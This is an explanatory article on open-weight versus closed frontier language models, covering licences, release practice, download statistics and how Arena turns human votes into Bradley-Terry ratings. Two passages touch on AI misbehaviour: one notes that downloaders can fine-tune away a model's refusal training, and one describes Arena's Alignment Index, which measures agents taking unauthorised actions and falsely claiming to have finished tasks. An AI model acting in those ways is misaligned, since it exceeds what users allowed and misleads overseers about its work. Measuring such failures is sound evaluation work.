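# Open-weight and closed frontier language models: the debate over release and the closed lead on human-preference leaderboards

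## What makes a language model open or closed?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train it on a large body of writing, which produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. If the developer publishes this file for anyone to download, the model is open-weight. Other developers keep the file on their own computers and sell access to the model, which is then called closed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, while most of the leading Chinese developers publish weights.

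People disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time. Part of the dispute is about capability. Closed models have held most of the top places on public leaderboards that rank models by human votes, but it is not obvious how large their lead is. The rest is about consequences. Researchers and companies can do a great deal with a downloaded model, but so can criminals, and a developer cannot withdraw weights after publishing them.

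### Weights, and what a download allows

The program turns the text so far into numbers, multiplies these by the weights in one layer after another, and calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, or token. Software sets the weights during training by comparing these probabilities with real text and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, distinguishes the weights from two other things a working model needs: the architecture, which is the plan of the calculation, and the inference code, which carries it out.

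Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (also called parameters). The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), small enough to fit on an ordinary external disk. Running the model is harder because the computer must hold all 2.8 trillion weights in fast memory, which takes a server full of specialised chips, even though the model uses only about 50 billion of them for each token, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026).

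Most people never handle a model's weights. They use a chat website or an API, an interface for sending text to a model on the provider's computers and receiving text back. API customers pay by the token.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines without sending prompts to its developer. They can also record the intermediate numbers the model computes while answering and test what happens when they change them. They can keep using their copy even if the developer retires the model or cuts off customers, whether by choice or under government order. Users who rely on an API would lose access in those cases. In the summer of 2026, for example, a brief US ban stopped overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5, an episode that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times recalled in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (2026).

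Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, or a broadcaster on a language with few speakers. Some providers sell fine-tuning through an API, but they run the training themselves and can refuse a job. Users who download a model decide how to fine-tune it, including whether to train away its refusals.

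Some of a closed model's safeguards would not carry over if its weights were released. Closed providers train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts and close the ones that break the rules. Refusal training changes the weights, so it is included in a download, but filters and monitoring run on the provider's servers and are not. When the French company Mistral published Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion weights, in autumn 2026, it claimed an average refusal rate of 96.6% on three tests of harmful requests, which it said was the highest of any open-weight model. According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), it also warned that whoever hosts the model must build their own safeguards.

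Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, does not require the weights of the model that supplies the outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on text that its own large R1 model had written. One of these, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights, had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). Anyone with an API account can collect answers from a closed model for the same purpose, though developers of closed models object to this.

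### The range of release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of openness: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. People use a hosted model through a website. An API lets outsiders build on the model and test it at scale, while the provider can still monitor their use and limit its rate. Downloadable models lack some component, usually the training data, while fully open models include everything. Solaiman finds that, generally, the more open a system is, the better outsiders can audit and study it, and the less its developer can control its use. She wrote the paper at Hugging Face, a company that has an interest in openness and runs the site where most developers post their weights, but she states the risks of greater openness plainly.

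For language models in 2026 the licence matters as much as the means of access, and four arrangements cover most of the field.

| What the developer releases | Example | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access and an API | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, US) | Paid use under the provider's rules |
| Weights, with a restricted licence | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, China) | Large resellers need a separate agreement |
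| Weights, with a permissive licence | GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai, China) | MIT licence: any use, including resale |
| Weights, training code and data | Olmo 3 (Ai2, US) | Apache 2.0 licence: any use, including resale |

The restricted licences mostly concern money. Moonshot's applies to any company that sells access to models as a service and, together with its affiliates, has revenue above $20 million over twelve months. Almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds that threshold, which Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls "comically low". A university or a bank can still run K3 for its own use, but a large hosting company needs an agreement with Moonshot to sell it.

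Z.ai attached a milder condition to GLM-5.3, the larger counterpart of the Flash model. A company that sells model access and earns more than $10 billion a year must pass a security review by Z.ai, which decides what the review covers. The Italian firm noze points out in *GLM-5.3* that, for nearly everyone else, the terms work like the MIT licence, a long-established software licence that permits almost anything.

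Moonshot and Z.ai had both imposed fewer conditions before. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, in July 2025, only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under plain MIT terms and, as SemiAnalysis notes, advertised it as having "no regional limits". Chinese licences had become more permissive during 2025, according to a Stanford analysis that The Decoder summarised in *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Two licences are too few to establish a trend, and Z.ai kept MIT terms for the Flash model, but both developers now want some control over big resellers of their largest models.

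Staged release describes the timing of access more than the kind, and it can end anywhere on the scale. Moonshot offered K3 only through its own platform from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and planned to hold the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It published them on 25 August, three days early. The delay helps only if the weights don't leak before then. Stability AI also began with a hosted release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and Solaiman records that the weights leaked twelve days later.

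### Why open weights are seldom open source

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". Willison gives Moonshot credit for instead writing "open weight" throughout its own materials. The distinction has had a formal basis since late 2024, when the Open Source Initiative approved a definition of open source AI.

Under that definition, a system is open source if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose without asking permission. To let people exercise those freedoms, the developer must also supply the parameters, the complete source code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the data, including where it came from and how it was selected and filtered, but InfoQ (2024) noted that the developer need not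 publish every item. This exception allows for data that the developer cannot lawfully share.

The older definition for software was based on source code because programmers change a program by editing its source. The Open Source Initiative says in its questions and answers on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that nobody had a clear answer when it asked what the equivalent was for AI. One candidate is the weights alone, since most people who adapt a model fine-tune the published file and don't need the training data. But someone who wants to know whether a model learned from a particular book, or to rebuild it without that book, can't do so with only the weights, and so has little freedom to study the model.

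Most open-weight frontier models fail to meet the definition, whatever their licence, because they lack the required information about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided it. The finding is easier to believe because Mozilla campaigns for open AI and would have preferred the opposite result. Solaiman lists intellectual property, consent and privacy among developers' reasons for withholding such material. The licences of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 also fail to meet the definition, because each makes some commercial uses depend on the developer's approval. GLM-5.3-Flash's MIT licence has no such clause, but releasing the weights under that licence does not provide the missing data information.

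Some language models are open source in the strict sense. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its datasets and training artefacts, and InfoQ (2025) notes that researchers can start from any checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from partway through training. Ai2 sets a stricter standard than the Open Source Initiative because it wants developers to publish the data itself. A Swiss public consortium has also released a national model with its weights, data and training code. These projects are much smaller than those at the frontier. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights (VentureBeat, *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning*), about 1/87 as many as Kimi K3.

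### Major releases since 2019

OpenAI brought the question of release to public attention with GPT-2. In 2019 it published the model in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, and used the time to study possible harms with outside partners. It offered its next model, GPT-3, through an API. Solaiman charted releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that closed and limited access became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion weights tended to be open, and larger ones, particularly from big companies, tended to be closed. The main exceptions came from groups formed to be open, such as BigScience, whose more than 1,000 researchers built BLOOM.

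Meta broke with the other large companies in 2023 by giving LLaMA to approved researchers in February and releasing Llama 2 in July under a licence that let most businesses use it. Lambert and Brand write that for most of that year, developers of open models built mainly on these two models and Mistral's early ones. By December, 57% of new derivatives (fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions) were based on a Mistral model. Llama 3, released in April 2024, and Llama 3.1, released that July, made Meta's models the main base again.

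In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, under the MIT licence. It rivalled closed American models at a much lower running cost, according to Clubic's *La nouvelle route de la soie ?*. Other Chinese companies followed, including Baidu, which released Ernie 4.5 in June. Baidu's chief executive had argued for closed models until then. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first downloadable language models since GPT-2, in sizes of about 20 and 120 billion weights. By the following spring these models had more monthly downloads than all of Mistral's releases combined.

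The Chinese open models released in 2026 were far larger. They included GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. According to Hugging Face figures reported by Global Times, the largest Chinese open model of each month from January to July had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights. The largest American one had fewer than 130 billion in five of those seven months. The exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion.

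### Who publishes weights now

"Open" and "closed" describe models better than they describe companies, because some companies release both kinds. In China, the publishers of open-weight models include the large technology companies Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance and Xiaomi, and the younger firms DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Mistral is the main European publisher. The many American publishers include chip makers, research institutes and developers of closed models that also publish a second, open-weight line, such as Google with Gemma and OpenAI with gpt-oss. Meta, whose flagship models are now closed, released new downloadable weights in the summer of 2026. Amazon released its first open-weight model in December, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026).

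Lambert and Brand have made the most careful count of model downloads. They followed about 1,500 mainstream language models on Hugging Face and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026, cumulative downloads had reached 1.15 billion for China (about 56%), 723 million for the United States and 163 million for Europe. They run a project that argues for more investment in open models, and a widening Chinese lead helps their case, but they publish their list of models and explain their method.

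Nearly all of that lead comes from one company, Qwen, which accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. Without it, the Chinese total would be about 208 million, well under a third of the American one. Many of Qwen's downloads are of very small models, which automated software tests download repeatedly, whereas a company that downloads a huge model once and serves it to millions of people may add only one download to the count. DeepSeek leads among models with more than 250 billion weights, with 47% of downloads.

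Other counts also put Chinese models ahead, but by different margins. The Stanford analysis, which counted every download on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, gave Chinese developers 17.1% and American developers 15.8%. The concentration is clearer in research. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at scientific papers that relied on a single model family and found that Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices, with Qwen alone at 49.9%. Developers' own figures need more caution. The Qwen team claims over 300,000 derivatives of its models, while Hugging Face's autumn report put the number above 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

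Hugging Face is no longer a neutral party either. Nvidia bought it in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion, as Gillin (2026) recounts in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, and Nvidia sells the chips most people use to run downloaded models. Nvidia and its rival AMD each posted more than 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company. Many of these models were tuned to show off the companies' own hardware, and few were new models of the largest size. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) that most American open releases above 100 billion weights in that period were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models.

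## How do human votes become a leaderboard rating?

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a public website that ranks language models by its visitors' votes. Researchers from UC Berkeley and several other universities started it in spring 2023 under the name LMSYS. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described the original design when the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. The text leaderboard published on 22 November (Arena, 2026) ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes. The site now belongs to a company that, according to Arena's *FAQ*, makes its money by selling evaluations to businesses and model developers, so it has an interest in people taking its ratings seriously.

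### From a prompt to a counted vote

A visitor types a prompt on any topic, and the site sends it to two models. Their answers appear side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both before pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, then draws two new models. Visitors can also compare two named models of their choice, but Arena leaves those votes out of the rankings.

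The site chooses which two models a voter compares. Its original design favoured pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, usually gives publicly available models equal chances of appearing, but new and leading models appear more often. One of the two may be an unreleased model under a codename, and critics dispute whether this is fair.

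Arena discards some votes before it calculates ratings. It limits the number of votes it keeps on the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of the total. It also drops conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, which are under 4%. These figures come from a July 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded users whose voting looks statistically abnormal. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the board.

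The largest recent change is a new source of votes. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into contests between two randomly drawn models, and it has counted those votes since May. Their prompts are longer and more often involve coding. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the chat. Arena now estimates both biases and removes their effects from the ratings.

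### Why Arena gave up chess-style updates

Arena's first leaderboard used Elo ratings, which chess organisations have used for over 60 years. An Elo rating changes after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the probability of winning, calculated from the two ratings. K is the most a rating can change after one game.

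Suppose two models start at 1,000 points and K is 32. If A wins the first vote, it gains 16 points and B loses 16, because each had an even chance. A is now a 54.6% favourite, so if B wins the next vote, A loses about 17.5 points. Each model has won once, yet B is about three points ahead because its win came later. Favouring later results makes sense in chess, where recent games are the best evidence of a player's current strength, but it makes little sense for a model whose weights stay the same between votes.

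In LMSYS's December 2023 blog post *Chatbot Arena*, the site's operators reported that updating ratings one vote at a time had made them vary considerably. They had worked around this by calculating Elo ratings for 1,000 random orderings of the votes. They then switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses all the votes at once to find the fixed ratings that make the observed results most probable, so the order of the votes no longer matters. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that a sequential rating adapts when conditions change but never settles, whereas a rating fitted to all the data settles on the true value if there is one.

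The new method assumes that a model stays the same, but a closed provider can change the model behind its API without notice. LMSYS had previously pooled votes for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When it separated them, the older version had 1,201 points and the newer one 1,152. Users might have preferred the older version, but the site's users or the opposing models could also have changed in between. LMSYS put the older version back online, and it did about as well over the next 1,000 votes. Arena now tries to rate fixed versions.

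### The win-rate formula

Bradley-Terry and Elo use the same formula for the probability that one model beats another. R_A and R_B are the two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Only the difference between two models' ratings matters. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds that the higher-rated model wins a vote, and smaller leads mean much less than many readers expect.

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
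|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 40 points | 55.7% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 76.0% |

LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, so a "win rate" of 55.7% means wins plus half the ties. The formula compares the models only with each other, so it cannot show that both answers were bad. If every model improved by the same amount, the ratings would not change.

An invented example shows how the fit works. Model X beats Y in 60 of 100 votes, Y beats Z in 60 of 100, and nobody has compared X with Z. Winning 60 votes and losing 40 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, which correspond to a rating gap of 400 × log10(1.5), or about 70 points. If Y's rating is 1,000, X's is 1,070 and Z's is 930. The formula then predicts that X would beat Z 69% of the time.

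Now suppose 100 people do compare X with Z, and X wins only 60 of those votes. No set of ratings can give 60% for all three pairs, because the gap between X and Z must equal the other two gaps added together. The fitted ratings are therefore a compromise, with X at 1,047, Y at 1,000 and Z at 953.

| Pair | Actual votes for the first model | Fitted gap | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 60 of 100 | 47 points | 56.7% |
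| Y against Z | 60 of 100 | 47 points | 56.7% |
| X against Z | 60 of 100 | 94 points | 63.3% |

The fitted win total for each model matches its actual total. X won 120 of its 200 votes, and its two fitted win rates also give a total of 120 wins. The fitted results for individual pairs do not match the votes exactly, because the method gives each model a single strength. If voters preferred X for poems and Z for code, the ratings would average over both tasks.

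### Why percentage gaps mislead

On the November 2026 board, the top two models had 1,527 and 1,520 points. The 0.5% difference between these ratings has no meaning as a percentage, because the Bradley-Terry model determines only how many points apart the models are. Whoever publishes the ratings must therefore choose the starting point. Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero and measured the others from there. Arena could subtract 1,000 from every rating without changing any prediction.

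A lead expressed as a percentage of a rating depends on where the scale's zero is set. A model with 1,500 points leads one with 1,460 by 2.7%. Subtracting 1,000 from both ratings raises the lead to 8.7%, and adding 10,000 instead lowers it to 0.3%, but the expected win rate is 55.7% in all three cases. For the same reason, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In the debate over open models, the choice of zero can make the same lead sound negligible or decisive. The gap in points and the win rate it implies don't depend on that choice. In November, the top two models were seven points apart, which gives the higher-rated model an expected win rate of 51.0%.

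### Uncertainty, rank spread and ties

Votes are a sample, so each rating comes with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in who voted and on what. Arena used to calculate this interval by repeatedly resampling its votes and refitting the ratings. Since July 2025 it has used a direct formula that gives nearly the same result. At the same time, it improved how it gives more weight to less frequent matchups, so that heavily sampled models do not dominate the fit. The improved weighting made the intervals wider and produced more ties.

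Small rating gaps take many votes to establish. By a rough calculation, distinguishing a 10-point lead from a tie at the usual 95% confidence level takes about 4,600 direct votes between the two models, while a 40-point lead takes about 300. A model that has just reached the 1,000-vote minimum has a 95% confidence interval of about 22 points either way, even if its opponents' ratings are known exactly.

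In the sample results included with the code released with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, OpenAI's closed o3 had a rating of 1,079 (interval 1,073 to 1,086), and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 had 1,074 (interval 1,067 to 1,082). If the two errors are independent, the five-point gap is about as large as its standard error, so the votes do not show which model people preferred.

Arena now lists two kinds of rank. The raw rank sorts models by rating, with no ties. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own.

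Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, even if the votes are enough to separate them. For example, three models with rating intervals of 1,046–1,064, 1,036–1,054 and 1,027–1,045 have rank spreads of 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. The top and bottom models count as tied because both could be second, although their intervals don't overlap. The intervals are therefore a better guide than the tie label for comparing two particular models.

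More votes narrow a rating's confidence interval but do not correct a systematic bias. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated judges of unequal reliability and fitted a standard Bradley-Terry model that treated them as equally reliable. As the number of comparisons grew, the intervals contained the true value less and less often. They designed the study for language models acting as judges, but people also differ in how well they notice a better answer.

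### Style control

Voters tend to like long, well-formatted answers, which a developer can get a model to produce without making it more capable. Style control, which LMSYS introduced in August 2024, tries to separate out the effect of presentation. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, adds four features of each pair of answers to the Bradley-Terry fit: the differences in length and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The fit then estimates both the strength of each model and how much each feature helps an answer win.

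They measured the length difference relative to the combined length of the two answers, so an extra 20 tokens matter much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520, where they hardly matter. Length had by far the largest effect of the four. Once the fit accounted for style, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B rose.

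The method can also overcorrect. A longer answer may be better because it includes the reasoning, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate such cases from padding. They proposed randomised experiments to do so. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. A rival leaderboard from Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, also adjusts for length and formatting, and adds loading time, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

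A changelog entry from August 2025 implies that Arena already applied style control to its chat rankings by default. If so, the win rates in the table above are for two answers with the same length and formatting. They do not measure how often people pick each model, because the adjustment removes the effect of style, which may be part of a model's appeal.

### What a preference vote measures

A vote records which of two answers a person preferred, on a prompt that person chose. This has advantages over a fixed test, because developers cannot train on questions that nobody has asked yet, and many ordinary requests have no single right answer to mark against. In a conference talk, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction the "ultimate end-to-end metric". It is a reasonable measure for a company choosing a general chatbot.

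The voters and prompts are not representative. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models, and 77% of the conversations in their data were in English. The mix of prompts can greatly change the gap between two models. They compared GPT-4 with the open-weight Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics and had a newer version of GPT-4 pick the better answers. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python, a lead of nearly 600 rating points, but only 53% on film recommendations, a lead of about 20. The samples are small and the judge came from GPT-4's developer, but differences that large are unlikely to be noise. The coding prompts and harder prompts added since May 2026 could therefore move the ratings even if no model changed.

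Arena has responded to this by publishing separate rankings. Its Expert leaderboard, launched in November 2025, uses only the 5.5% of prompts that Arena classes as the most demanding. Arena reports that these prompts separate the models more sharply.

Voters also miss errors. Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to rejudge 160 of the site's contests without seeing the models' names and to check facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per contest. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90%. The researchers concluded that the votes were of decent quality and attributed most of the gap between the two rates to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

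In the same study, voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the open-weight Llama 2 13B in 81% of contests, but the two students who checked the facts preferred it in 87% and 89%. The win-rate formula turns the voters' figure into a lead of about 250 points and the students' into 330 to 370. The votes also understated GPT-4 Turbo's lead over the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is one small study of old models, but a gap on Arena may understate the difference in accuracy wherever voters cannot easily check the answers. *Style Over Substance* (2025) also supports this, as its evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

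Arena's text votes are also a poor measure of how well models handle long tasks, such as a week-long programming job. In the 2024 data, the average conversation had 1.3 turns and the average answer was 269 tokens, or about 200 words. In June 2026 Arena launched a separate leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It uses signs in the user's behaviour, such as downloading the finished file or asking for another attempt, rather than votes alone.

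Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that their study measured helpfulness and overlooked safety. A user who asks for something dangerous may well prefer the model that provides it, and votes do not measure harm avoided. In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which uses agent sessions to measure failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Arena publishes these results separately from the text ratings.

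## How far have closed models led the leaderboards since 2023?

A closed model had the highest Arena rating at every date in the table below, from May 2023 to November 2026. The closed lead over the best open-weight model was large at first, almost disappeared in August 2024 and again in February 2025, and had grown back by the end of 2025. In November 2026 it was 39 points, which by the win-rate formula means the closed leader would get about 56% of the votes in direct contests with the best open-weight model.

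### The lead since May 2023

Four of the seven figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), which exported Arena's historical ratings in March 2026. The other three, which have exact dates, come from copies of Arena's own leaderboards.

| Date | Best open-weight model | Points behind the closed leader | Closed leader's expected win rate |
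|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Vicuna-13B | 174 | 73.1% |
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 51.0% |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 50.7% |
| 5 December 2025 | Moonshot's best entry | 63 | 59.0% |
| 26 February 2026 | GLM-5 | 48 | 56.9% |
| March 2026 | GLM-5 | 49 | 57.0% |
| 18 November 2026 | Kimi K3 | 39 | 55.6% |

In May 2023 GPT-4 led Vicuna-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, by enough to win almost three votes in four. Stanford HAI attributes the gap's narrowing over the next fifteen months to stronger open-weight models, among them Mixtral, WizardLM and Llama 3.1 405B, and its later widening to new closed models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

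DeepSeek-R1 came between those two closed releases. In February 2025, the open-weight R1 had 1,400 points and OpenAI's closed o1 had 1,405, according to Stanford HAI's comparison of China with the United States. The same chapter claims that DeepSeek briefly surpassed the top American systems. These two ratings do not show that, though a five-point gap is too small to establish which model voters preferred.

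On 5 December 2025, closed models held the first 17 places on Arena. A Google model led with a score of 1491±7, and the best open-weight model, from Moonshot, was 18th with 1428±6. On 26 February 2026, an Anthropic model led with 1503±8, and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5 was 16th with 1455±7.

The lead has probably narrowed since December. If the errors in the ratings are independent, the gap was 63 ± 9 points in December and 39 ± 11 in November 2026. Chance would not easily produce that 24-point drop, but it could easily produce the nine-point difference between February and November.

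The choice of date also matters, because the gap looks smaller just after a major open release and larger after the next closed one. The two smallest gaps each came about a month after a major open release, Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The same effect appears with Kimi K3 within a single set of ratings. When Moonshot published K3's weights in late July 2026, the strongest closed model on the text board, by its November rating, was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It has 1,504 points to K3's 1,487, a lead of 17 points and an expected win rate of 52.4%. Newer models from Google, Meta and Anthropic then increased the closed lead to 39 points in under four months.

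### Why old and new ratings do not mix

Each row of the table compares two models at one date. Subtracting ratings from different dates would be a mistake, because Arena re-estimates old models along with new ones. The new estimates include votes against newer opponents, and Arena has changed its method several times. In May 2026, for example, it began counting votes from converted chats, including those collected since March, and warned in its changelog that some scores might shift slightly.

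The first row of the table shows how much this can matter. In the historical series, GPT-4 leads Vicuna-13B by 174 points. On the Arena board of 26 February 2026, the corresponding entries score 1,287 and 1,141, a lead of 146. GPT-4's expected win rate falls from 73% to 70%, although neither model changed.

The rating of GPT-4's March 2023 version has moved even more, from the 1,201 points the site's operators reported in December 2023 to about 1,288 on the November 2026 board. On that board, the open-weight Kimi K3 has 1,487 points, 199 more than GPT-4, so it would win about three in four votes against the best closed model of May 2023. Comparing K3's rating with GPT-4's old one would overstate the lead as 286 points.

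### What the AI Index counted

According to Stanford HAI, the top closed model led the top open-weight one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. Percentages of an Arena rating depend on an arbitrary zero, so the points are more useful. The lead grew from 7 points to 49, and the closed leader's expected share of the votes grew from 51% to 57%. The March figure is 3.4% in the body of the chapter, but the same 49 points are 3.3% of the closed model's rating (1,503) and 3.4% of the open-weight model's (1,454).

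The chapter's highlights also give the number of closed models in Arena's top ten as six, which is harder to reconcile with the leaderboards. Closed models held all of the top ten places on Arena on 26 February, and a chart later in the same chapter shows the top 15 text models, all closed.

The highlights do not explain the count, but counting only the best model from each developer reproduces it. On the February board the first ten developers were:

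- with a closed model as their best: Anthropic, Google, xAI, OpenAI, ByteDance and Baidu;
- with an open-weight model as their best: Z.ai, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

That gives six and four. If Stanford HAI counted this way, the figure describes companies and the word "models" is wrong. Readers could take "six of the top ten" to mean that open-weight models held four of the top ten places, when they held none.

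The same count on the November board also gives six and four, but with different companies. Meta has joined the closed group and Xiaomi the open one, while ByteDance and Baidu have dropped out of the top ten. Alibaba has moved from the open group to the closed one, because its highest-rated model in February had an Apache 2.0 licence and its highest-rated one in November is closed.

### The board of 18 November 2026

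Closed models hold the first 19 places on the Arena text board of 18 November. A Google model leads with 1526±10, and Kimi K3, the highest-ranked open-weight model, is 20th with 1487±4. Allowing for the error in both ratings, the lead is between 28 and 50 points, so the leader would win between 54% and 57% of votes against K3. The leader is new and has only 4,273 votes. Google's second-placed model has nearly five times as many votes and a rating of 1522±5, which is 35 points above K3 and gives it an expected win rate of 55% against K3.

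These win rates count a tie as half a win. Arena also calculates the leaderboard without ties, and on that version Google's model scores 1550±13 and Kimi K3 scores 1501±6. The gap grows to 49 points because only decisive votes remain, and Google's model would win 57% of those between the two. Vote totals on the two versions show that roughly a quarter of these models' votes were ties. In 100 contests between them, Google's model should therefore win about 43 and Kimi K3 about 32, with about 25 ties.

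K3's rank makes it look further behind than its rating does. GLM-5 was 16th in February and trailed by 48 points, while K3 was 20th in November and trailed by 39. There are now more closed models near the top, and one company can hold many places with successive versions and settings of the same model. Anthropic holds nine of the first 19 places, and Google and Meta hold five each. OpenAI's best model is 23rd with 1485±4, two points below K3 and statistically level with it. The best model from xAI, which Arena now lists as SpaceXAI, is 40th with 1475±5.

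Of the 19 closed models above K3, ten have intervals entirely above K3's, which is why K3's rank spread runs from 11 to 32 on Arena. The other nine have intervals that overlap with K3's, so voters do not measurably prefer them. Claude Opus 4.6, which led the board in February and still has 1,503 points, is one of the ten. In November, voters therefore still preferred a closed model from the start of the year to the best open-weight model, though its expected win rate against K3 was only 52.3%.

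The closed lead is slightly larger if only MIT-licensed models count. The highest-ranked entry that Arena labels as MIT-licensed is a Z.ai model in 28th place with 1482±5, 44 points behind the leader. That label may be incomplete, since Z.ai attached a condition for very large resellers to GLM-5.3. The next MIT entry is a Xiaomi model in 31st place with 1480±9, so a user who insists on plain MIT terms gives up at most a few points compared with K3.

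It is less certain whether another Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is open-weight. Arena lists it 24th with 1485±10, under a licence named after the model. The licence does not prove that anyone can download the weights, and their availability remains unconfirmed. The size of the closed lead is the same either way, because K3.1 Pro scores two points lower than K3.

By 22 November, Arena had added Google's Gemini 4 Neon, whose score of 1,512 points moved K3 down a place. The top 15 models were all closed, and the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, had gained one point.

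Open-weight models do better when cost is also considered. Arena plots models' ratings against their median cost per task and marks the models that no cheaper model beats. On 22 November, it marked ten models. The three with the highest ratings were closed Google models, and the other seven were open-weight, led by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 1,481. The plot covers only about a quarter of the models on the leaderboard, because Arena lacked cost data for the rest.

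### Closed does not mean American

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, but they also make closed ones, so the divide between closed and open models is not the same as the one between America and China. The first 100 places on the November Arena board include 78 closed models, 12 of them Chinese: six from Alibaba, three from Baidu, and one each from ByteDance, StepFun and Xiaomi. Another 21 places belong to open-weight models, 19 of them Chinese and two American. Kimi K3.1 Pro holds the remaining place.

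For part of the year, the top-ranked Chinese model was closed. On the February Arena leaderboard, a ByteDance model ranked tenth with a score of 1470±9, above every open-weight model. In March, Stanford HAI put the leading American model 39 points ahead of the leading Chinese model, ByteDance's closed Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, and 49 points ahead of the open-weight GLM-5. The closed Chinese model therefore led the open-weight one by 10 points.

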